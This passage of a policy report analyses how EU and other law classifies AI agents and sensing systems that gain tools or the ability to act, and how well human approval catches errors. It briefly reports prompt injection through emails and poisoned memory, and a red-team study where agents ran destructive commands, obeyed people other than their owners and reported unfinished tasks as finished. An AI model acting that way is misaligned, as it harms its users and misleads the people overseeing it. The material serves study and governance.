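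Under this test, the assistant that only reads and summarises has two of the three properties and is acceptable. But the AEPD counts changes to an agent's own long-term memory as actions, so an assistant that remembers what it reads could have all three properties even if it sends nothing. A malicious email could then affect the summaries it writes weeks later.

A limit on what the assistant may do is reliable only if it is enforced technically. Nannini and colleagues say the provider should leave the delete function out of the interface the model uses. They stress that telling the model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because injected text or unexpected behaviour may override it. They derive this from Article 15 of the AI Act, which binds only high-risk systems. For the building firm's ordinary assistant, a similar duty would have to come from the GDPR's security rules or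 the Cyber Resilience Act.

The rule of 2 is guidance, and the AEPD presents it as a minimum focused on cybersecurity. It does not catch accidental errors: an assistant that handles only verified invoices has at most two of the properties, but it can still pay the same invoice twice. The rule is still a quick way to decide when an added tool deserves attention, and it is hard to avoid by rewording a product description.

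### When tools count against the model

Tools can also affect the legal category of the model inside an agent. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU market or society. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The European Commission can also designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), using the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) covers evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission says can be decisive.

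The Commission assesses the model in general, and the duties fall on the company that provides it, so the building firm's payment tool would not turn the model into one with systemic risk. Hacker and Holweg add that, under the Commission's current guidelines, connecting a model to tools does not make the agent's builder a model provider. The builder would have to alter the model itself, roughly by using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

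Providers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the code's safety chapter requires every provider to assess four risks: loss of control over the model, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, including some typical of agents, such as collusion between AI systems.

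The provider then has to test what the model can do when it has tools and software that lets it work through a task in many steps, as well as how it answers isolated questions. Independent evaluators play a key part. The provider estimates the possible harm and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

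An experiment by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Nannini and colleagues, shows why including the tools matters. The researchers tried to provoke misbehavior in working agents that had email, long-term memory and a command line. Some agents carried out destructive commands, obeyed people other than their owners or reported unfinished tasks as finished. A chatbot without those tools might have agreed to the same requests but could not have carried them out.

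A tool's danger also depends on the model that uses it. A more capable model can do more with permission to run commands, so a law that listed dangerous tools would soon be out of date. The Code's approach of testing the model and tools together should stay useful for longer, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that model providers cannot fully anticipate the risks of a particular agent with its own tools and surroundings. The building firm's supplier knows those details, but the AI Act doesn't require it to run similar tests unless the assistant is high-risk.

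### Can the existing rules cope?

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, concluded that the technical standards for the AI Act "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Kolt and two of the non-profit's staff, Gardhouse and Oueslati, make a related criticism of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and consistent. Accuracy is easy to measure for an image-recognition system because each answer is right or wrong. It is harder to measure for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, because the agent has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and reasonable people may disagree about the correct decision.

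Agents can perform unevenly. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. It found suppliers and adjusted its stock to what employees wanted, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked. Models have improved a lot since then, so the losses are little evidence of how current ones would perform. The experiment still illustrates how a single accuracy score can hide the failures that matter.

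According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents*, the Act names familiar attacks such as data poisoning but omits prompt injection. This criticism is a little unfair, because Article 15 also mentions inputs designed to make a model err, which reasonably describes an email with a hidden instruction. The bigger problem is that Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and an assistant with access to a company's inbox and bank account usually is not one.

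Hacker and Holweg see "no major urgency for regulatory reform". They argue that most of an agent's risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already regulates, and that the rest depends on how people use the agent. They also think cybersecurity and liability law fill many of the gaps, so they would not create a new category for agents yet. They do want smaller changes, such as requiring model providers to share information with companies that turn a general-purpose agent into a high-risk one.

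Their more original proposals concern contracts. A "traffic light" system would give each agent a standard, machine-readable statement of what it may agree to. A supplier's software could then read that the building firm's assistant may order bricks but not sell the firm's van. A separate list would bar agents from certain transactions or require extra safeguards, for instance above €1 million. These proposals tie the legal effect of an act to the authority behind it, as the law already does for human employees.

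The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Hacker and Holweg accept that the Act's rules on logs and human oversight will be difficult to apply to agents. Most of the technical standards are unfinished, so nobody can yet test The Future Society's prediction. But Hacker and Holweg rely too heavily on related laws. Cybersecurity law does not cover the assistant's ordinary mistakes, and product liability law does not cover purely financial loss. A firm that bought the assistant can negotiate a better contract, but a stranger whose account it closes by mistake has no contract to rely on.

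### Singapore and the United States

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which deals with tools more directly than the AI Act does. It advises organisations to consider whether an agent can only read data or can also change it, whether its actions are reversible, and how autonomous it is. It then advises them to limit the agent's tools and data accordingly and to decide when a person must approve its actions. A building firm that followed this advice would reassess its assistant before letting it send email, and again before letting it make payments.

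The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and its work on agents focuses on technical standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Nannini and colleagues. A request for information that NIST had issued in January covered prompt injection, data poisoning, agents that meet the literal terms of a goal but defeat its purpose, and identity management. One agent may hold passwords for email, customer records and payments at once, and access systems designed for human staff handle this badly. Nannini and colleagues recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to perform.

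Both programmes come closer than the AI Act to treating each new tool as a reason to reassess the system, but neither imposes a legal penalty for ignoring the result. American standards could still gain some legal force if courts use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In the EU, a provider whose assistant writes to strangers without identifying itself risks a fine, but the AI Act imposes no additional duty when the same assistant gains access to the company's bank account.

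## Does human approval justify a lighter category?

Under the EU AI Act, an assistant that sends its own emails must tell the people it writes to that it is AI, unless an employee properly reviews and sends each message. Similarly, Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and California exempts automated decisions that a qualified person reviews. Spain's data protection authority lets an agent combine all three risky properties if someone supervises it.

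Lighter treatment for systems that need human approval is based on the assumption that the person will catch the machine's errors. Legislators and courts don't always accept that assumption. Human involvement does not take a use off the AI Act's high-risk list, and in SCHUFA the Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision because lenders almost always followed it. Whether approval deserves lighter treatment depends on how often people reject bad advice, which researchers can measure.

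### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). An approval step can prevent only errors of commission, because nobody asks the reviewer about a gun that the software did not detect.

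Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well human approval stops dangerous commands. Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

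The testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, and a developer whose own database was at risk would probably read more carefully. But even if real developers did three times as well as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

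*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined whether military training affects automation bias by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't prove it, because people who choose a military academy differ from the public in other ways. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

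Kahn's experiment tested something different from Anthropic's, in which the coding testers had to notice a danger that nobody had asked them to look for. Kahn's participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, which probably helped them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation if they had to decide before seeing it.

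People may supervise a machine less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Total errors may still fall as the machine improves, but lawmakers should not assume that the human check stays equally strong.

People can also reject good advice, a tendency known as algorithm aversion, so a high rate of refusals doesn't prove careful review. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

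### Do users of coding agents still approve each action?

Many people who could approve an AI agent's actions let it run without approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), which analysed millions of interactions, found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

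Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors and intervenes when necessary. Experienced users seem to move from the first role to the second. They still supervise the agent, but more like a driver watching a partly automated car, with the same risk of inattention.

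The same study covered agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. About 73% of their tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% of their actions appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude made these classifications from limited information, and some customers may review the agents' work later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

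By August, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which is more revealing. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read a plan and have opinions about it, whereas a request to run one command out of hundreds gets much less attention.

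A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, though users could choose another setting. If a system's legal category depended on a person approving every action, the category would change whenever a user or the company changed that setting.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the figures do not support the idea that a product is safer merely because a person must approve its actions.

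### The snack packet in Baltimore County

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells software that searches security camera footage for guns. Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, introduced it in 2023. The software raises alerts there, and people decide how to respond.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice and had been eating a packet of Doritos. The software flagged a possible gun, and Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image. A spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the image closely resembled a gun, so the staff "verified" it and forwarded it to the school system within seconds.

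Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) reports that the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it by 7:06. Under the school system's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the matter.

However, the alert had gone to fifteen people, ten of them in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of an investigation by the state's inspector general for education. Kenwood's principal was also on the list, for awareness only. The principal opened the video on a phone and paused it to enlarge the image, which the inspector general found could cause someone to overlook the cancellation message.

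At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the students' allegation that the principal sent a screenshot of the original footage. The officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a "suspicious person with a weapon". They had received the picture but had not heard about the cancellation. Allen says they pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, searched him and found only the packet.

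Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their lawyers include the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose *Omnilert Litigation* page says the students want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. The court has not yet ruled on their allegations.

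A system that only raised an alert thus led people to use force. The EU would probably not class it as high-risk, because the European Commission's draft guidelines generally exclude weapon detectors from that category. Omnilert's staff accepted the software's mistake, but the three reviewers at the next stage corrected it within two minutes. Their decision had no effect because the alert could reach armed officers by another route, so automation bias alone does not explain the outcome. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same software but sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police.

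Human reviewers also seem to do useful work, based on the inspector general's figures. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the schools over two years required a police call. At those rates, 10,000 flags would produce 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. Some of the alerts that didn't require a police call were not errors, since they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

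Human reviewers cannot correct a missed detection, because they receive no alert to review. A student injured in a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. That claim is also unproven.

### How many requests can one person handle?

The reviewers in Baltimore County took one to two minutes. If a careful check takes 90 seconds, one person working without a break can check 40 alerts an hour. If 120 alerts arrive each hour, the organisation needs three reviewers, or a single reviewer will have only 30 seconds for each alert.

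In practice even 40 an hour is too many, because alerts do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before a review starts:

wait = (share of time busy × review time) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

With 20 alerts an hour, the reviewer is busy half the time, and the average wait is (0.5 × 90) ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 45 seconds. The wait rises steeply after that:

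| Alerts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 36 | 90% | 6 minutes 45 seconds |

In version 3 of the system in the public square, an operator approves each drone launch. In the Montgomery County trial, drones arrived nearly eight minutes before patrol cars. If 36 alerts came in each hour and the operator took 90 seconds to check each one, the average alert would take 8 minutes 15 seconds to clear, including its wait in the queue. That would erase the drones' head start and put the operator under strong pressure to approve launches without looking. Coding agents create the same problem on a smaller scale. A developer who spent 30 seconds on each of 200 permission prompts would lose 100 minutes of the working day.

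The calculation shows when careful review becomes impossible, but it does not predict how many mistakes a hurried reviewer will make. Studies conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

Having enough time helps a reviewer little without independent information. According to a commentary in FedScoop, a news site covering US government technology, a reviewer may technically satisfy a rule while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. An operator who sees only "gunshot, 94% confidence" has nothing to check it against. The original sound or a second camera would help more than the software's own explanation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking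 the output is easy compared with doing the whole task unaided.

The reviewer also needs the authority to refuse, and refusing must not be much riskier or harder than approving. If the police discipline operators for declining launches that turn out to be necessary, but ignore needless launches, operators will approve nearly everything. Small inconveniences can also discourage refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

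Finally, the reviewer's decision must determine what happens next. Baltimore County's reviewers had enough time, training and authority to cancel the alert, but not enough to stop anyone else from acting on it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Providers can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

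Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. It mentions automation bias but only requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, and knowing about a bias does not reliably prevent it. The Article also sets no minimum review time or maximum number of requests, though a regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if the reviewer has only three seconds per alert.

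The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, is much more specific. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This makes approval a condition of acting, which Baltimore County's procedure did not do. The rule would not cover a weapon detector, however, because that software does not identify anyone.

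A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each would accept a false match half the time and their errors are independent, both will accept it only 25% of the time. But a false match usually involves two people who look alike, so whatever misled the first reviewer may well mislead the second. Requiring the reviewers to work separately should at least stop the second from simply endorsing the first one's answer.

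The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or refusal at the border. A country that uses the exception could require two people to confirm a match at a private venue but only one at a police station.

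### Can oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be able to override it, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green objects to all of them on the grounds that people generally cannot provide the protection the policies promise. For example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk assessment software, but typically to detain defendants it recommended releasing.

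Green argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives officials a false sense of security, and they adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the clerk or officer who approved its output. Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, provided they kept their own discretion. The court was satisfied in that case because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that a score is useless for improving sentences unless it influences some of them.

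This is a strong argument against treating a reviewer's mere presence as a safeguard, but its claim about what people can do is less well supported. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. Studies in which experts did work that matched their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias or none. Green also cites a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

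So human review can work when trained people do a familiar task, with information of their own and time to use it. Green does not propose abandoning human review, but would require a public agency to justify a tool in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain approval after public review before using the tool. The reply to Green therefore supports much of Green's remedy, because someone has to find out whether a particular arrangement works.

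The fairest basis for a lighter legal category is the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop. If they stop 14%, as in Anthropic's experiment, a system that asks for approval is nearly as dangerous as one that does not, and the law should treat the two alike. If they stop 95%, lighter duties may be reasonable. Regulators have not yet agreed how to draw this distinction. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still difficult to define when oversight is "effective" under the AI Act.

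Anthropic's method of planting a known error would be a practical start. A city could occasionally play recorded fireworks near the square's microphones and count how often the operator of version 3 declines to launch the drone. It would also need to play recorded gunshots, because otherwise an operator who refused every launch would get a perfect score.

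## What happens when the ability to act is added after sale?

A sensing system can gain the ability to act long after it is sold, just as users of Claude Code can switch off its approval prompts long after installing it. A software update may let a camera open a gate, or a customer may connect a microphone to another company's drone. The company that assessed the original product may not know about the change. In the EU, the AI Act and other product safety laws determine who must assess the changed system, and product liability law determines who pays if it injures someone.

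### How a customer can become the provider

Most of the AI Act's duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three situations in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on those duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
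- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 25(1) does not mention actuation. Suppose the building firm hires a contractor to give its email assistant access to the company bank account. That would not make the assistant high-risk, so Article 25(1) would not apply. It would apply if the contractor adapted the assistant to rank job applicants, even without adding any tools. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chat system becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has changed the system's purpose, whether or not it has changed the technology.

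Once the duties move, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new provider. The Act has always required it to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access. In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Disclosing failure modes is especially useful when someone adds actuation, because the same false alarm can then do more harm.

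However, the original provider does not owe this cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A contract clause could therefore leave the new provider with all the duties but little of the information it needs to meet them. Schnurr notes that the Act does not settle what form this restriction must take, or whether technical safeguards must support it. Article 25(4) separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. It has no equivalent opt-out, so a supplier that has opted out of the first duty may still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

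The opt-out should not protect a company whose manual explains how to connect its detector to a drone. When the European Commission decides whether a system is high-risk, it already disregards disclaimers that contradict the provider's other materials, and the same approach would make sense here.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose the provider assessed. The modified system then needs a new conformity assessment. According to Schnurr, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require a company to repeat tests on aspects the change does not affect.

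Schnurr's examples of changes that can affect compliance include new functions that let a system use external tools and operate more autonomously. The Act therefore comes close to treating a new ability to act as a substantial modification, but only for systems that are already high-risk. Even for those systems, switching on a mode in which the system acts alone is not a substantial modification if the provider's initial assessment covered that mode. This exception is sensible if the provider has tested the mode, as the maker of an insulin pump must, but not if it has only mentioned the mode in a document.

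The Commission has not yet explained which changes it will treat as substantial modifications. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* says that, for now, the only conclusive criterion is that the provider did not foresee the change. Schnurr recommends lists of examples like those for medical devices, and suggests that regulators periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. He also warns that a very broad definition would discourage companies from improving their products. Schnurr's paper comes from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, but the concern is fair, because companies would probably fix fewer bugs if they had to repeat an assessment after every fix.

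The Machinery Regulation has a parallel rule that depends more directly on hazard. Under Article 3(16), a physical or digital modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The modification must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Anyone who makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, except a non-professional who modifies a machine for personal use.

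For example, a factory might install software that doubles the speed of a robot arm. If the existing scanner and brakes can still stop the arm before it reaches anyone, the modification is probably not substantial. If the factory has to add another scanner and reprogram the safety controls, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified arm.

Connecting a fixed camera to a motor is different because the camera was never machinery, so the added actuation triggers the change in legal category. Whoever combines the two for a specific application may have built a new machine, which needs a full assessment.

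A significant change in design also ends the AI Act's grace period for systems already on sale. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider that redesigned its drone software in 2028 so that its drones could launch without approval could therefore lose a grace period that would otherwise have lasted until August 2030.

### When linked products count as one system

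A system often gains the ability to act when someone connects two products that each seem harmless. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems treat several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If that combined purpose is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the whole configuration is high-risk, even if some of its parts would be exempt on their own. The draft explicitly extends this to agents that coordinate through linked actions.

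Suppose one agent collects job applications, another summarises them, and a third invites some applicants to interviews based on the summaries. A provider could describe each agent as an administrative tool, but together they select candidates. The Commission's approach would prevent the provider from avoiding the high-risk category by splitting the work.

An exception covers functions that are separable from the high-risk system, enter service independently and do not contribute to its purpose. An agent that books a meeting room after a manager has chosen the candidates should qualify. Procedural or preparatory functions can also keep their exemption if they are separable and their outputs do not materially influence the individual case.

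This rule helps classify a combined system, but it does not determine who is responsible when one part changes. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates how risky surgery would be for each patient, and a ward monitor uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold. The first system's maker then releases a planned update that improves the estimates for elderly patients. The ward monitor may now perform worse because its maker tested it with the old estimates, yet neither company has necessarily made a substantial modification.

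The same thing could happen in the public square. Suppose an update makes the gunshot detector more sensitive, and alerts rise from 20 to 36 an hour. The launch software is unchanged, but alerts may now wait several minutes for the operator's review. Whoever assesses the combined system should therefore set a maximum number of alerts per hour and treat any update that pushes alerts above it as a change to the whole system.

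### Who pays for harm after a change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. It treats software as a product, whether on a device or in the cloud.

Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the start date by a day, so the Directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December. The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products. Reed Smith reported in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the new Directive into national law. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that Austria and Bulgaria still had only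 drafts in late November. A separate proposal on liability for AI would have harmonised more of the national rules, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after sale. The new Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. It also removes the defence if the manufacturer fails to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that can still send updates generally retains control, so it could remain responsible for many connected devices for years.

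A manufacturer also has control over another company's component if it authorises or consents to the connection. Merely making the connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid the connection does not count as consent. In the Directive's example, a television maker that presents a video app as part of its product is also liable for defects in the app, even though the customer has to download it from another company.

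Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. If it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also alters the hazard or increases the risk. Connecting a sensor to a heavy motor could easily meet this test. The modifier is not liable for defects in parts that the modification did not affect.

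The Directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to property used only for work or the loss of data used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not support a claim by themselves. A person hit by a falling drone may therefore have a claim under the Directive, but a person whose garden it films will need to rely on other law.

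### A sensor maker, an integrator and a city

Suppose a company sells a gunshot detector that only alerts an operator. An integrator connects it to a drone and sells the police a package in which the operator approves each launch. Months later, the city switches on automatic launch. These are versions 2, 3 and 4 of the system in the public square, and a different organisation is responsible for each change.

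The sensor maker is the provider of an AI system that is not high-risk. It can still face a product liability claim if the detector misses a gunshot and someone is hurt, because a court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so. The Directive's example is a smoke alarm. The victim would normally have to prove that an alert would have prevented the injury, which may be difficult.

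The integrator's position depends on whether launching the drone counts as dispatching an emergency service. If it does, the package is high-risk and the integrator is its provider, because it either has changed the detector's purpose or sells a new combined system under its own name. The sensor maker must then cooperate unless it has opted out. If the launch does not count as emergency dispatch, nobody has high-risk duties at this stage.

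The city's position depends on what the integrator assessed and how the police use the drone:

| Before the change | What the city does | Likely result under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, with automatic launch covered by the assessment | Selects automatic launch in the settings | The integrator remains the provider |
| High-risk, with only approved launches covered by the assessment | Bypasses the approval step | The city becomes the provider if this affects compliance |
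| Not high-risk | Switches on automatic launch but uses the drone as before | Nobody has high-risk duties |
| Not high-risk | Also waits for the drone's pictures before deciding whether to send officers | The city may become the provider by changing the purpose |

In the second case, bypassing approval does not change whether the system is high-risk, but the integrator may have relied on the operator to meet the Act's requirement for human oversight. Removing the operator can therefore be a substantial modification. If it is, the system would need another assessment, and the city would have to carry it out even though it did not write the software.

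The outcome is less clear if the integrator includes a switch for automatic launch but tells customers not to use it. The integrator has foreseen that someone might turn it on, but may not have assessed the result. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it requires deployers to follow the instructions, so both the integrator and the city could be in breach. The integrator should not be able to avoid the assessment by telling customers not to use the switch.

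Suppose the system launches a drone after a false alert, and the drone falls on a passer-by. The passer-by can claim from the integrator if the package was defective. The sensor maker may also be liable if a defect in its detector made the package defective, but it has a defence if the fault lay in the integrator's design. A court would have to consider which other products people could be expected to use with the detector. A false alarm rate that is acceptable when an operator checks every alert may be unacceptable if the sensor maker expected customers to connect drones.

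The city's liability as a manufacturer is doubtful for two reasons. First, the Directive's definition of control includes the ability to supply updates, so read literally, it may place the city's change within the integrator's control even if the integrator never agreed to it. A fairer test would be whether the integrator made or authorised that particular change. Second, the Directive requires the modifier to supply the product or put it into service, and it defines both in terms of commercial activity. A recital includes products made for publicly funded services, but it does not clearly settle whether this covers a city that modifies a drone for its own police. The passer-by might still have a claim against the city under national law.

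### Adding sensing to a machine that already acts

A machine that already acts can also gain new ways of sensing. According to the EFF, the surveillance company Flock Safety turned its police drones into "flying ALPRs" (automated licence plate readers) in 2025. Reading plates from drone footage takes very little additional software. A drone flying to a complaint about loud music could then record where many drivers have parked, even though its route and the streets it films haven't changed.

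In the EU, this update would probably not make the drone high-risk, because the Commission's draft generally excludes number plate readers. It would not normally affect the drone's status under aviation law either. Data protection law would be the main constraint, because the police would be using the footage for a new purpose. In the United States, a few plate readings would probably not amount to a search, but records from many flights could raise the same objection as Baltimore's aerial surveillance programme.

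An update that added live face recognition would bring the drone under the AI Act's ban or, where an exception applies, its high-risk rules. A company or police force that added this function to a system that was not high-risk could become its provider under Article 25(1).

The same can happen in a warehouse. A robot might use a camera to avoid workers, and their employer might later use AI to evaluate their performance from the footage. Evaluating workers is a listed high-risk use, so the new software would be high-risk even though the robot moves exactly as before.

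### Behaviour that changes without an update

An agent can also change without anyone installing anything. It may store information or adjust to feedback, and so respond differently a few months after the sale. Nannini and colleagues call this behavioural drift. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements.

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot show that the changes were among those documented, or be sure that its original evidence on accuracy and human oversight still applies.

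Suppose a recruitment agent stores in memory which applicants managers reject, and gradually starts to rank people with career breaks lower. The provider could detect this by repeatedly testing the agent on the same 100 pairs of applications, identical except that one applicant in each pair has a career break. If the agent ranked that applicant lower in 50 pairs at sale and in 80 pairs six months later, its behaviour would have changed substantially. A record of what it had stored might help explain why.

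The conclusion is convincing, but it does not mean that every agent that learns is unlawful. It concerns only high-risk agents, and a provider can make drift easier to trace by logging changes, repeating tests and limiting what the agent remembers.

An agent's purpose may drift as well as its performance. Schnurr considers a general-purpose agent that has access to a company's internal systems and begins to contribute to a high-risk activity such as recruitment, though nobody has deployed it for that. Article 25(1) applies when someone modifies the intended purpose, and it is hard to say that anyone has done so here. Schnurr asks the Commission for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the company that uses it.

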